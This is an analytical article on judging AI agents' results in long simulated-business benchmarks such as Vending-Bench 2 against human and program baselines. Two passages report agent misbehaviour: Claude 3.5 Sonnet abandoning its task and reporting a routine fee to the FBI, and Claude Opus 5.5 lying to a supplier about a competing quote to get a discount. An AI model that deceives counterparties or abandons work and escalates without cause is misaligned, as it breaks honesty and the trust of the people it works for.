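# The gap between AI agents and a competent human on long business tasks

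## Long business tasks and the reference points for judging them

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, web search and payments over many steps, without a person directing each step. Since 2025 several research groups have tested agents by having them run a simulated business for months of simulated time and counting the money at the end. The company Andon Labs built one of these tests, Vending-Bench, in which the business is a single vending machine. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra held the top score on the second version of the test in September 2026, with an average of $15,515 at the end of the simulated year, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

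That number alone doesn't show whether the model did well. The model started with $500, so it made a profit of about $41 a day. For one machine, that could be excellent or poor, depending on how many customers walk past and how cheaply the owner can buy drinks. In a simulation, the designers' choices shape both. To judge the score, we need to know what a competent person would have made with the same machine. Few such figures exist, and they do not all describe the same kind of person.

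### What makes a business task long

A long-horizon task has hundreds or thousands of steps, and early decisions affect later results. A run is one complete attempt at such a task by one model or person. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a vending machine business because each step is simple. Any recent model can order cola, fill a slot and set a price, so an agent that fails over several months has probably failed to coordinate the steps over time rather than to carry out any one of them.

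Their early runs show how one small mistake can lead to others. When an agent placed an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date. The goods could arrive late in the day, but several models tried to restock that morning and failed. A person would have checked again in the evening. In one run with no sales, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead concluded that the business had collapsed, announced its closure, and then reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime.

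*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of long test. Most require many steps to reach a defined goal, such as completing a workflow across several websites. Others, including Vending-Bench 2 and AutoVend, run for a fixed period of simulated time, during which costs accrue whether or not the agent acts. Because these tasks have no point of completion, the result is how much money the agent has when time runs out, and a week of inaction means a week of fees and lost sales. Simulated supermarkets and online shops now use the same design. In AutoVend, one agent runs 20 vending machines from a shared warehouse for 180 simulated days.

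These tests are hard to interpret because they score models in money. Most tests of language models report the percentage of questions answered correctly, which has a floor and a ceiling. A score of 90% means the model missed one question in ten, however others scored. Backlund and Petersson point out that their dollar score has no defined upper limit, so nobody can say exactly when models have reached the top of the scale. The score also depends on the test's design. If the designers doubled the number of customers, every competent player would earn more without being any better at business. Equal gains in dollars also may not reflect equal gains in skill. Steady restocking might earn a player the first few thousand dollars, while the next few thousand might require finding cheaper suppliers.

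### How Vending-Bench works

In both versions of Vending-Bench, the agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. To find a supplier, it searches the web for wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and prices. The simulation generates their replies. In the first version, a second language model, GPT-4o, drafts each reply from real information about the wholesaler. The agent then orders by email, and the goods reach a storage room some days later.

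In the first version, the agent could not itself move goods from storage into the machine. It gave written instructions to a second agent, which stood in for a human worker and could stock the machine, collect the cash and set prices. The machine had twelve slots, six for small items and six for large ones. Each action took between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent could also wait until the next morning, when it learned what customers had bought.

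A formula determines those purchases. In the first version, as Backlund and Petersson describe it, the simulation stores three figures for each product: a reference price, a normal level of daily sales, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by one per cent. In an invented example, a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2.00 and has an elasticity of −2. At $2.20, ten per cent above the reference price, sales fall by about twenty per cent, to eight cans. Whether the higher price raises the daily margin depends on the wholesale cost. If the agent buys at $1.00 a can, the margin drops from $10.00 to $9.60, but if it buys at $1.50, the margin rises from $5.00 to $5.60. The best retail price therefore depends on the wholesale price the agent negotiates, so overpaying the supplier can also lead it to set the wrong retail price.

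The simulation next adjusts sales for the weekday, the month and the weather. It raises sales for a good variety of products and cuts them by up to half for an excessive one. Finally, it adds random noise and caps sales at the stock in the machine. Players do not see the formula and have to infer it from what sells.

Andon Labs released the second version of Vending-Bench in November 2025, nine months after the first. *Vending-Bench 2* presents most of the changes as lessons from real vending machines that the company had set up.

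| | Vending-Bench (February 2025) | Vending-Bench 2 (November 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a run | Up to 2,000 messages, however many days they cover | One simulated year, usually 3,000 to 6,000 messages |
| Early end | 10 consecutive days with the fee unpaid | More than 10 consecutive days with the fee unpaid |
| Suppliers | Answer enquiries and fill orders | May quote unreasonable prices, switch the terms after an offer, or go out of business |
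| Deliveries | Arrive a few days after the order | May come late or fail |
| Customers | Buy or do not buy | May also demand refunds |
| Score | Cash, plus money still in the machine, plus unsold stock at its wholesale price | Money balance only |

The money balance is the cash in the agent's account at the end of the year, and the agent is told that nothing else counts. An unsold can that cost $1 added $1 to the score in the first version but adds nothing in the second, so a sensible player lets the stock run down in the last weeks. The fixed year also gives every surviving player the same number of days to sell. Under the old cap on messages, an agent that used more messages per day had fewer days.

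*Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of Andon Labs' page, mentions two more rules. The agent pays $100 for every million tokens (word fragments) it writes, and it can see only about the last 69,000 tokens of its history, compared with 30,000 in most runs of the first version. It therefore has to keep notes on anything older. A person would face neither rule in that form, so anyone comparing the two has to decide whether the person should also pay a fee for thinking.

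### From doing nothing to perfect play

The lowest useful reference point is the do-nothing score, which is what a player gets by only letting the days pass. In Vending-Bench 2, such a player has 500 − 2*d* dollars after *d* days and runs out of money on day 250. The daily fee goes unpaid from day 251, and the run ends on day 261, the eleventh unpaid day in a row. (The charge for writing would end the run slightly sooner, since even waiting takes a few words a day.) The do-nothing score is therefore $0, not the starting $500. A player who ends the year with exactly $500 has made enough from sales to cover the goods and $730 in fees. The older model Grok 4.3 ended with an average of $35, barely above the do-nothing score.

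In the first version, the score for doing nothing depended on the length of the run, which made low scores misleading. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet run that wrote to the FBI ended with $476, which is the starting $500 minus twelve daily fees. GPT-4o sold an average of 258 items per run and ended with a mean net worth of $335. An agent that gave up almost at once therefore outscored one that traded badly for longer. Version 2 removes that advantage by fixing the run at one year, so an agent that stops working keeps paying the daily fee.

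The reference points above the floor involve people. A human baseline is the human score against which a model's score is compared. A measured baseline comes from having people do the task, so it depends partly on their luck and habits. An estimated baseline is a calculation of what a person would do, made without anyone doing the task, and it depends on the assumptions behind the calculation. Either kind can describe people of very different ability.

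The typical human score is the middle of the range of scores that people from a stated population would get. The definition has to specify the population, since twenty students and twenty shop managers would probably produce different middles, and it has to require a reasonable number of players. Backlund and Petersson had one person play the first version for five hours, which gives a measured baseline but doesn't show where the middle of the range is.

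A good player is a capable person who learns the task, analyses the sales data and negotiates well. Andon Labs estimates that such a player would earn about $63,000 a year, roughly four times the best model's score in September 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, attributes the figure to "a strong human strategy", but the machine-written summary of Andon Labs' page opens by calling it the "$63k human baseline". A reader who sees only the second phrase may assume that an ordinary person would earn $63,000 from the machine, which no one has shown.

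An expert starts the task with knowledge that a good player has to acquire during the run. This can be knowledge of the business or of the simulation. Someone who has run vending machines for ten years knows what a case of cola should cost and which snacks sell outdoors, but doesn't know this simulation's demand formula. Someone who has played the simulation thirty times may know in detail how it behaves without being able to run a real machine. Their scores could differ widely, so an expert baseline should be reported with the kind of expertise it measures.

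The highest reference point is the theoretical optimum, the best score the rules allow, whether or not anyone could reach it. Much of the gap between it and good play comes from missing information. In AutoVend, the agent chooses from a catalogue of 1,372 products with no sales history and no view of underlying demand. A player who could see the demand figures would stock the shelves correctly from the first delivery, but a real player, human or model, must take weeks and spend money to find out what sells. The optimum is even harder to determine in Vending-Bench, because players negotiate the cost of goods by email and a sufficiently persuasive one might push it very low.

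Shi and colleagues wrote a fixed program for AutoVend as another reference point, one that doesn't require a human. The program follows textbook methods of stock control. It estimates demand from the last 30 days of sales, orders enough to balance the cost of missed sales against the cost of storage and spoilage, restocks each site weekly and tries out small price changes. It uses only information available to the agents. Starting from 40,000 yuan, the program finished with about 211,000. Four of the five models tested averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and only GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program, with 309,000.

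A player who did nothing would have finished with 25,600 yuan, since rent on 20 machines at 4 yuan a day would have taken 14,400 of the starting 40,000 over 180 days. All fifteen model runs ended above 40,000. The four models therefore look profitable compared with doing nothing, but poor compared with a simple program. The program is a useful check because anyone can run it again and get nearly the same result. Its score doesn't show what a person would earn, though, since a person might earn less through inattention, or more by noticing something the textbook leaves out.

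Interpreting the $15,515 therefore requires answering three questions. The first is whether the human figure beside it comes from watching people play, and how many, or from a calculation, and on which assumptions. The second is how that figure relates to the theoretical optimum, and what keeps people below it. The third is what the gap between model and human consists of. A model that earns a quarter of a good player's money might be worse at everything, or it might match the player at most of the work and earn less because of one weakness, such as paying suppliers too much.

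## Baselines from people who did the task

A person who ran the simulated machine in the first version of Vending-Bench scored $844.05. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 on the same test, so by early 2025 a model had apparently overtaken people at this job. For the second version, Andon Labs estimates that a good player would make about $63,000, far more than any model has. The new rules explain part of the reversal, but the human baseline also changed from one person's actual score to an estimate for a good player.

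### Who plays, and under what conditions

Researchers first have to choose which population to draw players from. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn unfamiliar games, used 21 to 30 college students for each game. *RuleSmith* (2026), a study of language models that balance the rules of a strategy game, used three of the paper's authors as the human players. They had only the rulebook as instructions, but people who work on a game's rules usually know more about the game than the rulebook contains. A model that loses to them might still beat most newcomers.

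Human baselines also depend on practice. For *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)*, Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues (2025) built a simulation in which the player runs a theme park, and put it online with a public leaderboard. Their data suggest that people reach their best scores after five or six complete games. Recording only first games would have made the same people look much less able.

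Pay affects how hard people try and how they play. *Learn2Play Bench* paid every student for taking part and added rewards for the highest scores. Bonuses like these help keep people attentive for hours. In a business game, they could also encourage gambling, since a player well behind the leaders loses nothing by spending the whole balance on one risky order. Paying each player a share of the profit would reduce that temptation.

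Giving people and agents equal tools is hard, because one side can be worse equipped even when both have the same controls. *Learn2Play Bench* barred its students from using AI or writing code. This rule keeps the score a measure of human performance, but it can also take away ordinary aids. A shopkeeper would use a spreadsheet to track sales, and some agents can run code to do the same calculation.

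Even small changes in test conditions can change human scores considerably. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people questions about pictures. They showed each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the person liked, and gave the question either beforehand or only afterwards. Average accuracy on the same 960 questions ranged from 66.9% to 81.0% across these conditions. Of the 20 models they tested, 13 beat the people who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and got the question afterwards, but only six beat those who got the question first and had unlimited time. A simulated business leaves far more room for such differences, because the researchers also decide how many hours players get, whether they may sleep on a decision, and what notes they may keep.

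The last step is to reduce the scores to one figure. The median describes the typical person. The mean gives the average earnings, though one very profitable run can pull it up. The best score depends heavily on how many people played. The best of *n* people drawn at random from a population will on average outrank *n*/(*n* + 1) of it, which is 50% for one player, 86% for six and 97% for 30. *Learn2Play Bench* selects the top one, three and five players in each game by their highest score, so its human figures describe strong students when they played well.

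Readers often can't find out which of these choices the researchers made. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests with questions about pictures. Of these, 52 had no human score, and another 28 gave a score without saying how many people it came from. Only one gave a time limit. The studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but nobody can reconstruct them from the papers.

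*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has a checklist that would suit business simulations just as well. A developer who publishes a human baseline under this standard gives:

- the number of people, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them
- their results, and any differences between the human test and the model test
- a reason for the choice of statistic, if it is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model
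- the testing conditions, including the resources people had.

For a business simulation, the list should also include practice, pay, hours played and the number of simulated days covered.

### The person who earned $844.05

Backlund and Petersson put a person in the model's place. The player typed messages and selected tools in a chat window, had no prior knowledge of the task, and had to work out the rules from the instructions and what happened during the session. The session lasted five hours and covered 67 simulated days, about four and a half minutes per simulated day.

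The player tried to negotiate prices, bought a wide variety of products to see what sold, and searched the web for past sales statistics. The player kept supplier addresses and account numbers in the scratchpad, a note-taking tool the models also had. Unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the player never noticed that sales rose on particular days of the week.

Each model had five runs. The first four columns of figures below come from Backlund and Petersson. The last is the gain over the starting $500 divided by the length of the run. For the models, this length is estimated from the average day on which sales stopped and the average share of the run that had passed by then.

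| Player | Mean net worth | Worst run | Items sold (mean) | Days until sales stopped (mean) | Gain per simulated day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 | about $14 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 | about $3.80 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 | $5.14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 | about $1.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 | about $0.85 |

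The human run ended at its five-hour limit with the person still selling, whereas the models could continue until they had used 2,000 messages or gone bankrupt. An average Sonnet run lasted about 124 days. Sonnet's total gain was five times the person's, but its gain per day was less than three times as large. If the person had kept gaining $5.14 a day, they would have reached about $1,140 by day 124, still only half of Sonnet's average.

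o3-mini finished $63 ahead of the person in total but earned less per day, even if its runs ended on the day sales stopped. Earning $407 over 86 days works out to $4.73 a day.

Daily earnings aren't a perfectly fair measure either. Every player spends the opening days finding a supplier and waiting for the first delivery, and those days make up a larger share of a 67-day run than of a 124-day run. The person would probably have earned more per day in a longer run.

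The person's weakness was sales volume. They sold five items a day, while Sonnet sold about fifteen until its sales stopped. With the daily fee added back, the person made about $1.39 on each item, compared with roughly $1.25 for Sonnet and less than 60 cents for GPT-4o mini. Backlund and Petersson say GPT-4o mini set its prices too low.

Sonnet's average was higher than the person's result, but at least two of its five runs finished below the person. Only three runs ended with more than the starting $500, and those three averaged nearly $3,400, which raised the mean.

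The choice of score also matters. Sonnet's net worth included a lot of unsold stock. On cash alone, the measure used in version 2, Backlund and Petersson found the person roughly level with Sonnet. Neither was trying to maximise cash, so this doesn't show who would have won under the newer rule, but it makes the gap look less certain.

### How much one player can establish

The run shows that a newcomer can learn the job from the instructions, keep the machine going for 67 days and make a profit. Its result is also a lower limit on the best a person can do in five hours.

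We can learn almost nothing about the typical human from one player's score. A person drawn at random is as likely to score above the population's median as below it, and we can't tell which from a single score. With several players, the median lies between the lowest and highest scores unless every player scores on the same side of it. The probability of that is 2 × (1/2)^*n* for *n* players, or 25% for three players and about 3% for six.

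When a model beats everyone who played, a similar calculation gives a lower limit on the share of people it outscores. If the model's average score is higher than the scores of a share *p* of the population, the chance that it beats all *n* people in a random sample is *p*^*n*. A model that is better than only 5% of people has a 5% chance of beating a single player, so at the usual 95% confidence level, beating one person only sets the lower limit for *p* at 5%. Beating six out of six raises the limit to 61%, and beating 20 out of 20 raises it to 86%.

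Sonnet's average was 2.6 times the person's score, but even a margin that wide doesn't make the comparison reliable. It would be impressive if people's scores were all close together, but it could be ordinary if some people earn ten times as much as others. Finding out how much people's scores vary would require more players.

Backlund and Petersson acknowledge that they have only one human sample and can't compare variances. They still expect people to vary much less than models, partly because the player thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely however often they played. The player's opinion is weak evidence because their one run had already gone well. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues are less cautious. They note that Vending-Bench had one participant, then in the next sentence describe it as "already saturated, with LLMs outperforming humans," although the comparison is between some models'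 average results and that one person's result.

More runs from the same people average out luck but not differences in skill between people. If *k* people each play *m* runs, the variance of their average is *B*/*k* + *W*/(*km*), where *B* is the variance in skill between people and *W* is the variance that luck adds from one run to the next. Increasing *m* shrinks only the second term. In *RuleSmith*, three people played 120 games in total and won 80% of the 60 games against the larger of two models, with a 95% interval of 68% to 88%. That interval treats every game as independent, so it describes how reliably these three people beat the model, and a fourth person could be much better or much worse.

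### What happened when more people played

*FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how widely beginners' results can vary. It describes a simulation in which a player manages a football club for 20 simulated years, trading footballers, negotiating contracts and answering to a board that can dismiss the manager. A dismissed manager may restart up to three times, with a larger score penalty each time. Six people played, all for the first time.

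| Player | Score | Outcome | Hours | Seconds per decision stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 74.64 | Finished 20 years | 10 | 91 |
| H2 | 59.95 | Finished 20 years | 4 | 36 |
| H3 | 5.39 | Out in year 10.8 | 4 | 71 |
| H4 | 2.47 | Out in year 10.7 | 5 | 91 |
| H5 | 0.41 | Out in year 7.8 | 1.5 | 33 |
| H6 | −3.78 | Out in year 12.3 | 2 | 30 |

If the researchers had recruited only one person, as Andon Labs did, their human baseline could have been any of the scores in the second column. The score combines trophies, growth in the club's value and squad value on a logarithmic scale, so a score of 75 isn't fifteen times as good as a score of 5. Still, four of the six people finished below a simple fixed program, which averaged 17, and the other two finished far above it.

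How the models compare with people depends on which human score is used. The median of the six human scores is 3.9, the mean is 23.2 and the best is 74.6. The weakest of the 15 models averaged 36.9, so all of them beat both the median and the mean. Only 12 beat the best player, whom the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, leads by 16 points. Wang and colleagues place the frontier models between untrained people and a program that can see the game's hidden information, which is fair as long as the people are described as untrained.

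Taking longer over decisions did not reliably lead to success. H1 succeeded after spending ten hours on the game, but H4 took just as long over each decision and lost the job four times. H2 finished all 20 years at little more than half a minute per stop. Six people are too few to separate the effects of care, talent and luck. Their results do undermine the idea that people rarely go bankrupt in long business games, at least in one as unforgiving as this.

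*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from AutoVend's, reported the opposite result. Players ran an online shop for 365 simulated days, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit. The three human players had no e-commerce experience but finished with an average of 217,610 yuan. The best of 16 combinations of model and software framework averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3% of the human figure. A rule-based program made 24,480 yuan.

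Both studies used beginners, so knowing that a player is a beginner does little to predict their score. How much harm a mistake does may explain part of the difference. A MerchantBench shop buys an item from the supplier only after a customer has ordered it, so a badly chosen product mostly wastes a place in the catalogue. An FM-Bench manager who signs an expensive player has to keep paying the wages, and can then be dismissed after one bad season. People who learn by trial and error will do much better where mistakes do little harm. Vending-Bench seems to fall in between, since the player pays for goods before selling them but the daily fee is small.

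Three people are enough to show that the MerchantBench models of July 2026 missed something untrained people could find, but too few to establish how large the gap is. Even if the three were a random sample, there would be a one-in-four chance that the median person's result fell outside the range of theirs.

Mini Amusement Parks has a much more demanding human reference. Anyone could play online, repeat the same park layout and share strategies with others. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues use the resulting scores as an "aspirational ceiling", set at 100% for each layout. GPT-5, the best model they tested, reached 8.80% on the easy setting, which lasts 50 simulated days, and 4.44% on the medium setting, which lasts 100. Part of this gap may reflect unequal conditions, since people could practice without limit, while GPT-5 had a manual but no practice and saw only the last five turns of its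 own history.

Lack of practice is unlikely to explain the whole gap. After 100 days in a practice mode, GPT-5's score barely changed on the easy setting (8.70%) and rose to 6.52% on the medium setting. That is a small gain, but 100 days is only two easy games or one medium game, and people needed five or six games. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may well do better. The gap also depends on the map. Across the three layouts on the easy setting, human scores ranged from about 482,000 to 2.46 million, and GPT-5 reached 6% to 12% of the human score.

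The largest group of players took part in a study at the University of Cambridge. According to Entrepreneur, 344 people and one model, GPT-4o, played the head of a car company between February and July 2024. They had to raise the company's market value for as long as they could keep a virtual board from firing them. heise online's *AI as boss* describes the people as students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. GPT-4o did better than the people on many measures, including profitability and market share. But it did poorly at keeping the job, and Cambridge Judge Business School reports that it coped badly with unpredictable shocks.

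With 344 players, chance has little influence on the human average. But that average combines students and bank managers, and neither group runs car companies for a living. A model could beat the combined average while losing to the managers. The comparison also needs a sample of models. GPT-4o is now very old, and its results have only historical interest, but even in 2024 one model's results would have been weak evidence about AI in general.

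### Why so few people play a full year

At the pace of the Vending-Bench player, a simulated year would take about 27 hours. Twenty people playing one year each would need about 545 hours, or more than $13,000 in wages at $25 an hour, excluding the cost of organising the sessions. The models' runs on the first version took five to ten hours each, but nobody had to be present. The people in *MerchantBench* made an average of 8,311 tool calls per run, which would take 23 hours even at ten seconds a call.

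Researchers can make human baselines easier to collect by shortening the game. A round of Mini Amusement Parks takes a person about 50 minutes, so players could repeat it until they were good at it. But a game short enough for many volunteers to finish may no longer test whether a player stays organised for a year, which is what these simulations were built to test.

People also remember their earlier runs. A model can start each of five runs with no knowledge of the others, so the runs show how much its first attempts vary. A person starts a second run already knowing which suppliers are cheap and what customers buy, so collecting five human first attempts requires five people. Five runs by one person are still useful, but they measure how fast that person learns.

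People usually do worse on a first attempt than they would with practice. The Vending-Bench player spent part of their five hours working out how the simulation worked, and stopped before they could use much of what they had learned. A real owner would have years to use the same lessons. A beginner's first five hours are therefore too low a baseline for judging whether a model can replace an experienced worker, but a reasonable one for judging how quickly a model adapts to a new job.

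Fatigue should have the same effect. After 20 hours of restocking an imaginary machine, a person may stop comparing suppliers or leave prices alone because changing them is tedious. In MerchantBench, Shi, Tao and colleagues divided the year into half-day periods and checked whether the player had done anything in each. The three people acted in every period, while most of the models became inactive for long stretches. Boredom didn't stop the people from acting, but the check can't show whether their decisions were as careful in month eleven as in month two.

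Dropping out has the opposite effect, raising the human average if researchers leave out unfinished runs. People who finish a 27-hour game are probably more patient, and perhaps better at it, than those who give up early. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring players who quit under the same rule as those the board dismisses.

A measured baseline for Vending-Bench 2's full-year runs would face all of these problems, and Andon Labs published an estimate of $63,000 instead. *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires a developer without a human baseline to explain why one wasn't appropriate or feasible, and to describe how any expert judgement used in its place was reached. For the $63,000 estimate, that means stating the assumptions about customers, prices and suppliers behind it.

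## The $63,000 estimate of a good human player

Andon Labs calculated the $63,000 figure without having anyone play Vending-Bench 2. The company started from the first model runs on the new version and worked out what a good player could have done with the same machine:

1. Sell the most profitable product the models had found, which was family-size Doritos.
2. Negotiate supplier prices down by half.
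3. Collect sales data for 60 days and use it to work out the best set-up for the machine.
4. Earn $206 a day for 302 days.

The last step gives 206 × 302 = $62,212. Adding the starting $500 gives $62,712, which is closer to the published figure. This total is also fairer to compare with a model's money balance, which includes the $500 too.

The estimate counts 302 days of earnings, although 305 days remain after the first 60. A wait for the first delivery might explain the difference. The estimate also leaves out any earnings from the first two months. A player who only paid the daily fee would lose $126 in that time, while one who earned GPT-6 Astra's average of $41 a day would add about $2,600. It is unclear whether the $206 already accounts for the $2 daily fee, which comes to $604 over 302 days. None of these differences would change the total by more than about 4%.

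The $206 daily profit matters far more, but the estimate doesn't include a price, cost or sales volume for the Doritos. We need the equations that generate sales to see how that profit would change with a worse deal or a worse product.

### The sales equations

Version 2 keeps the sales equations of the first version. Backlund and Petersson describe them in words, as steps that the simulation runs once a day for each product in the machine. In symbols, the steps amount to:

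expected sales = *B* × [1 − *e*(*p* − *r*)/*r*] × *D* × *M* × *W* × *V*

*B* is the product's base sales per day, *r* its reference price, *p* the price the player sets, and *e* its price elasticity, written without the minus sign. In the first version, GPT-4o made up *B*, *r* and *e* for each product. *D*, *M*, *W* and *V* are the multipliers for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products. The simulation applies random noise and the stock limit last.

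Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that a snack has base sales of eight a day, a reference price of $6 and an elasticity of 1.5. At $7, one sixth above the reference price, the bracket equals 0.75, so the snack sells six on an average day. On a sunny summer Saturday, with multipliers of 1.3, 1.1 and 1.1 and a variety multiplier of 0.9, expected sales rise to about 8.5. If only seven are in the machine, it sells at most seven.

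The multipliers affect how much a player should stock but not the best price, because they scale sales by the same percentage at every price. The one exception is when the machine can't hold enough for a busy day. The player then earns more by raising the price until demand matches the stock.

### The most profitable price

Let *c* be what the player pays the supplier for one item. For each unit of base demand, meaning each sale a day the product would make at its reference price, daily profit is:

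profit = (*p* − *c*) × [1 − *e*(*p* − *r*)/*r*]

A higher price raises the margin in the first bracket and lowers sales in the second. Profit peaks where its derivative with respect to *p* is zero:

1 + *e* − 2*ep*/*r* + *ec*/*r* = 0

Solving for *p* gives the best price:

*p*\* = [*r*(1 + 1/*e*) + *c*]/2

The term *r*(1 + 1/*e*) is the price at which sales reach zero, so the best price is halfway between that and the unit cost. For the invented snack, sales reach zero at $10.

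| Unit cost | Best price | Sales per unit of base demand | Profit per unit of base demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $7.00 | 0.75 | $2.25 |
| $3 | $6.50 | 0.875 | $3.06 |
| $2 | $6.00 | 1.00 | $4.00 |
| $0 | $5.00 | 1.25 | $6.25 |

Cutting the cost from $4 to $2 raises profit by 78%. Most of the gain comes from paying less for the goods. A player who got the discount but left the price at $7 would make $3.75, and lowering the price to $6 would add only 25 cents.

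The size of the gain depends on the shape of the demand curve. In AutoVend, the simulation with 20 machines, sales are instead proportional to (*p*/*r*)^−*e*, so they shrink as the price rises but never reach zero. If we ignore competition from other products on the shelf, the best price is *e*/(*e* − 1) times the unit cost, and halving the cost multiplies profit by 2^(*e* − 1). Shi and colleagues set the elasticity *e* between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the site, so halving the cost would multiply profit by between 2.6 and 5.7. They chose these elasticities rather than measuring them, so they aren't evidence about real customers, but they show that a simulation's designers can greatly change how much bargaining is worth.

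### Buying at half price

Andon Labs calls the half-price assumption conservative because people often get goods free from its real vending machines. In one case, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated an agent-run machine into giving away its whole stock, and the machine went bankrupt. Andon Labs had handled the machine's hardware and software.

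The suppliers in Vending-Bench are also language models, so similar persuasion might work on them. But the reporters were customers taking stock from a shop, whereas a player has to get low prices from wholesalers for ten months. The shop was also an easier target, because even honest suppliers in version 2 of Vending-Bench try to get as much as they can from the buyer, according to Andon Labs. And when many people try to talk a machine out of its stock, the successful attempts are the ones that get reported.

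The prices models have paid in version 2 are more direct evidence, and they suggest smaller discounts. In one run Andon Labs describes, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a can of soda and asked its supplier for $1.00, but the supplier refused. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the false quote, which gave Opus a 26% discount. The competitor was evidently willing to sell at $1.00, so an honest buyer who collected enough quotes might have reached the same price.

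Another comparison gives a similar figure. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item on the November results, reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 bargained weakly and paid 40% more for the same goods. A buyer who got the lower price would pay 29% less than Fable did.

Supplier prices differ more between runs. One Grok 4.7 supplier charged $2.55 for cola, while Opus got soda for $1.00. The package sizes may differ, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, a player who starts with an expensive supplier might halve the cost by switching.

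The difficulty of halving the price therefore depends on the starting price, which the estimate doesn't specify. It is hard to halve a price that a model has already bargained down, but easier to halve a supplier's inflated first quote. In another run, Andon Labs' figures imply that Opus paid about $2.50 for a can of Red Bull. Half of that is $1.25, well below the $1.95 at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered it in the first version, where suppliers didn't try to exploit the buyer.

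### Finding the right product

Andon Labs also considers the choice of Doritos conservative, since its real machines have sold tungsten cubes for $500 each. A player selling something that valuable would need few customers. But such things sell in places unlike the simulated one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an agent named Claudius run a small shop in its office and told it that it could sell unusual items as well as snacks and drinks. Staff at an AI company may buy a metal cube as a joke. The machine in version 2 stands on a street in San Francisco, and the agent's instructions are to stock popular products from wholesalers. If a language model still sets base sales for each product, as in the first version, it would probably set them very low for a $500 cube.

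A stronger reason to call the choice conservative is that the early models tried only a small part of what wholesalers sell, so a more inventive player might well find a better product than Doritos.

On the other hand, Andon Labs knew which product was best because it could look back over finished runs, which a player on day one can't do. Many people would think of stocking Doritos, but fewer would choose family-size bags, because vending machine customers usually want a single portion. Picking the best product after the fact also tends to overstate its profitability. If several products are about equally profitable, the top one probably had some luck with random variation, weather or suppliers.

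We can check whether $206 a day is plausible by calculating how many bags a player would have to sell. At the $4 profit per bag in the invented example, it would be about 52 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sold about 15 items a day in the first version while its sales lasted. If version 2 has the same layout, only six of the twelve slots hold large items, so almost nine bags a day would have to sell from each, and the player would have to restock constantly. Even at $8 profit per bag, the player would have to sell about 26 a day.

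The figure is also far above what real machines seem to make. Shi and colleagues built AutoVend from six months of sales records for 99 machines, which sold 220,128 items, or about 12 per machine per day if every machine operated throughout. At that rate, a daily profit of $206 would require about $17 on each item. The best model in AutoVend gained about 75 yuan per machine per day, or a little over $10. The estimate may still be right for Vending-Bench 2, because the real machines have different customers and cheaper goods. But the $63,000 is an estimate of good play within one simulation, not of a competent vending machine owner's income.

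### Learning the set-up in 60 days

Andon Labs assumes that a good player could analyse the first 60 days of sales to find the best set-up, including which products to sell, what to charge, how many different products to offer and how much of each to stock.

Setting prices is probably the easy part. Demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, so a player can find the best price without knowing the elasticity or the reference price. Average sales at any two prices are enough to work out the line and the price at which sales reach zero. The best price is halfway between that price and the unit cost.

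However, noise makes small price changes nearly useless as tests. The invented snack sells, on average, eight a day at $6 and six a day at $7. If daily sales vary as much as random arrivals would (a Poisson distribution), a player who tries each price for a week will, in 95% of cases, measure a difference between −0.8 and 4.8 sales a day, a range that includes zero.

Testing prices that are further apart works much better. The snack sells 12 a day at $4 and four a day at $8. After a week at each price, the measured difference in daily sales would be between 5 and 11, which implies a best price between about $5.50 and $7.20 if the unit cost is $2. The true optimum is $6, and even the worst price in that range loses less than a tenth of the profit. Using whole weeks prevents weekday effects from distorting the comparison, and the player can test all the products in the machine during the same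 two weeks.

Real demand may be less predictable than this. Shi and colleagues found enough day-to-day variation in their records, after removing weekday patterns, that a machine averaging 12 sales a day would have a standard deviation of about eight, compared with 3.5 if customers arrived at random. If demand in Vending-Bench varied that much, a player would need to run longer tests or try more extreme prices.

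The fixed program that Shi and colleagues wrote for AutoVend suggests that simple methods are enough for pricing. Its prices earned only 4.32 yuan less per machine per day than the best prices would have, a shortfall of about 9% of what it gained. However, it could learn from 20 machines instead of one.

Choosing the products takes longer. A player who filled all twelve slots with new products every two weeks could try about 48 of them in 60 days. But $500 buys little of each of 48 products, and small orders get worse prices. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 ordered only small quantities and so never qualified for wholesale prices. The learning assumption therefore works against the half-price assumption, at least in the early weeks, because a player who has to buy a little of many products to learn what sells can't order enough of any one to get the discount.

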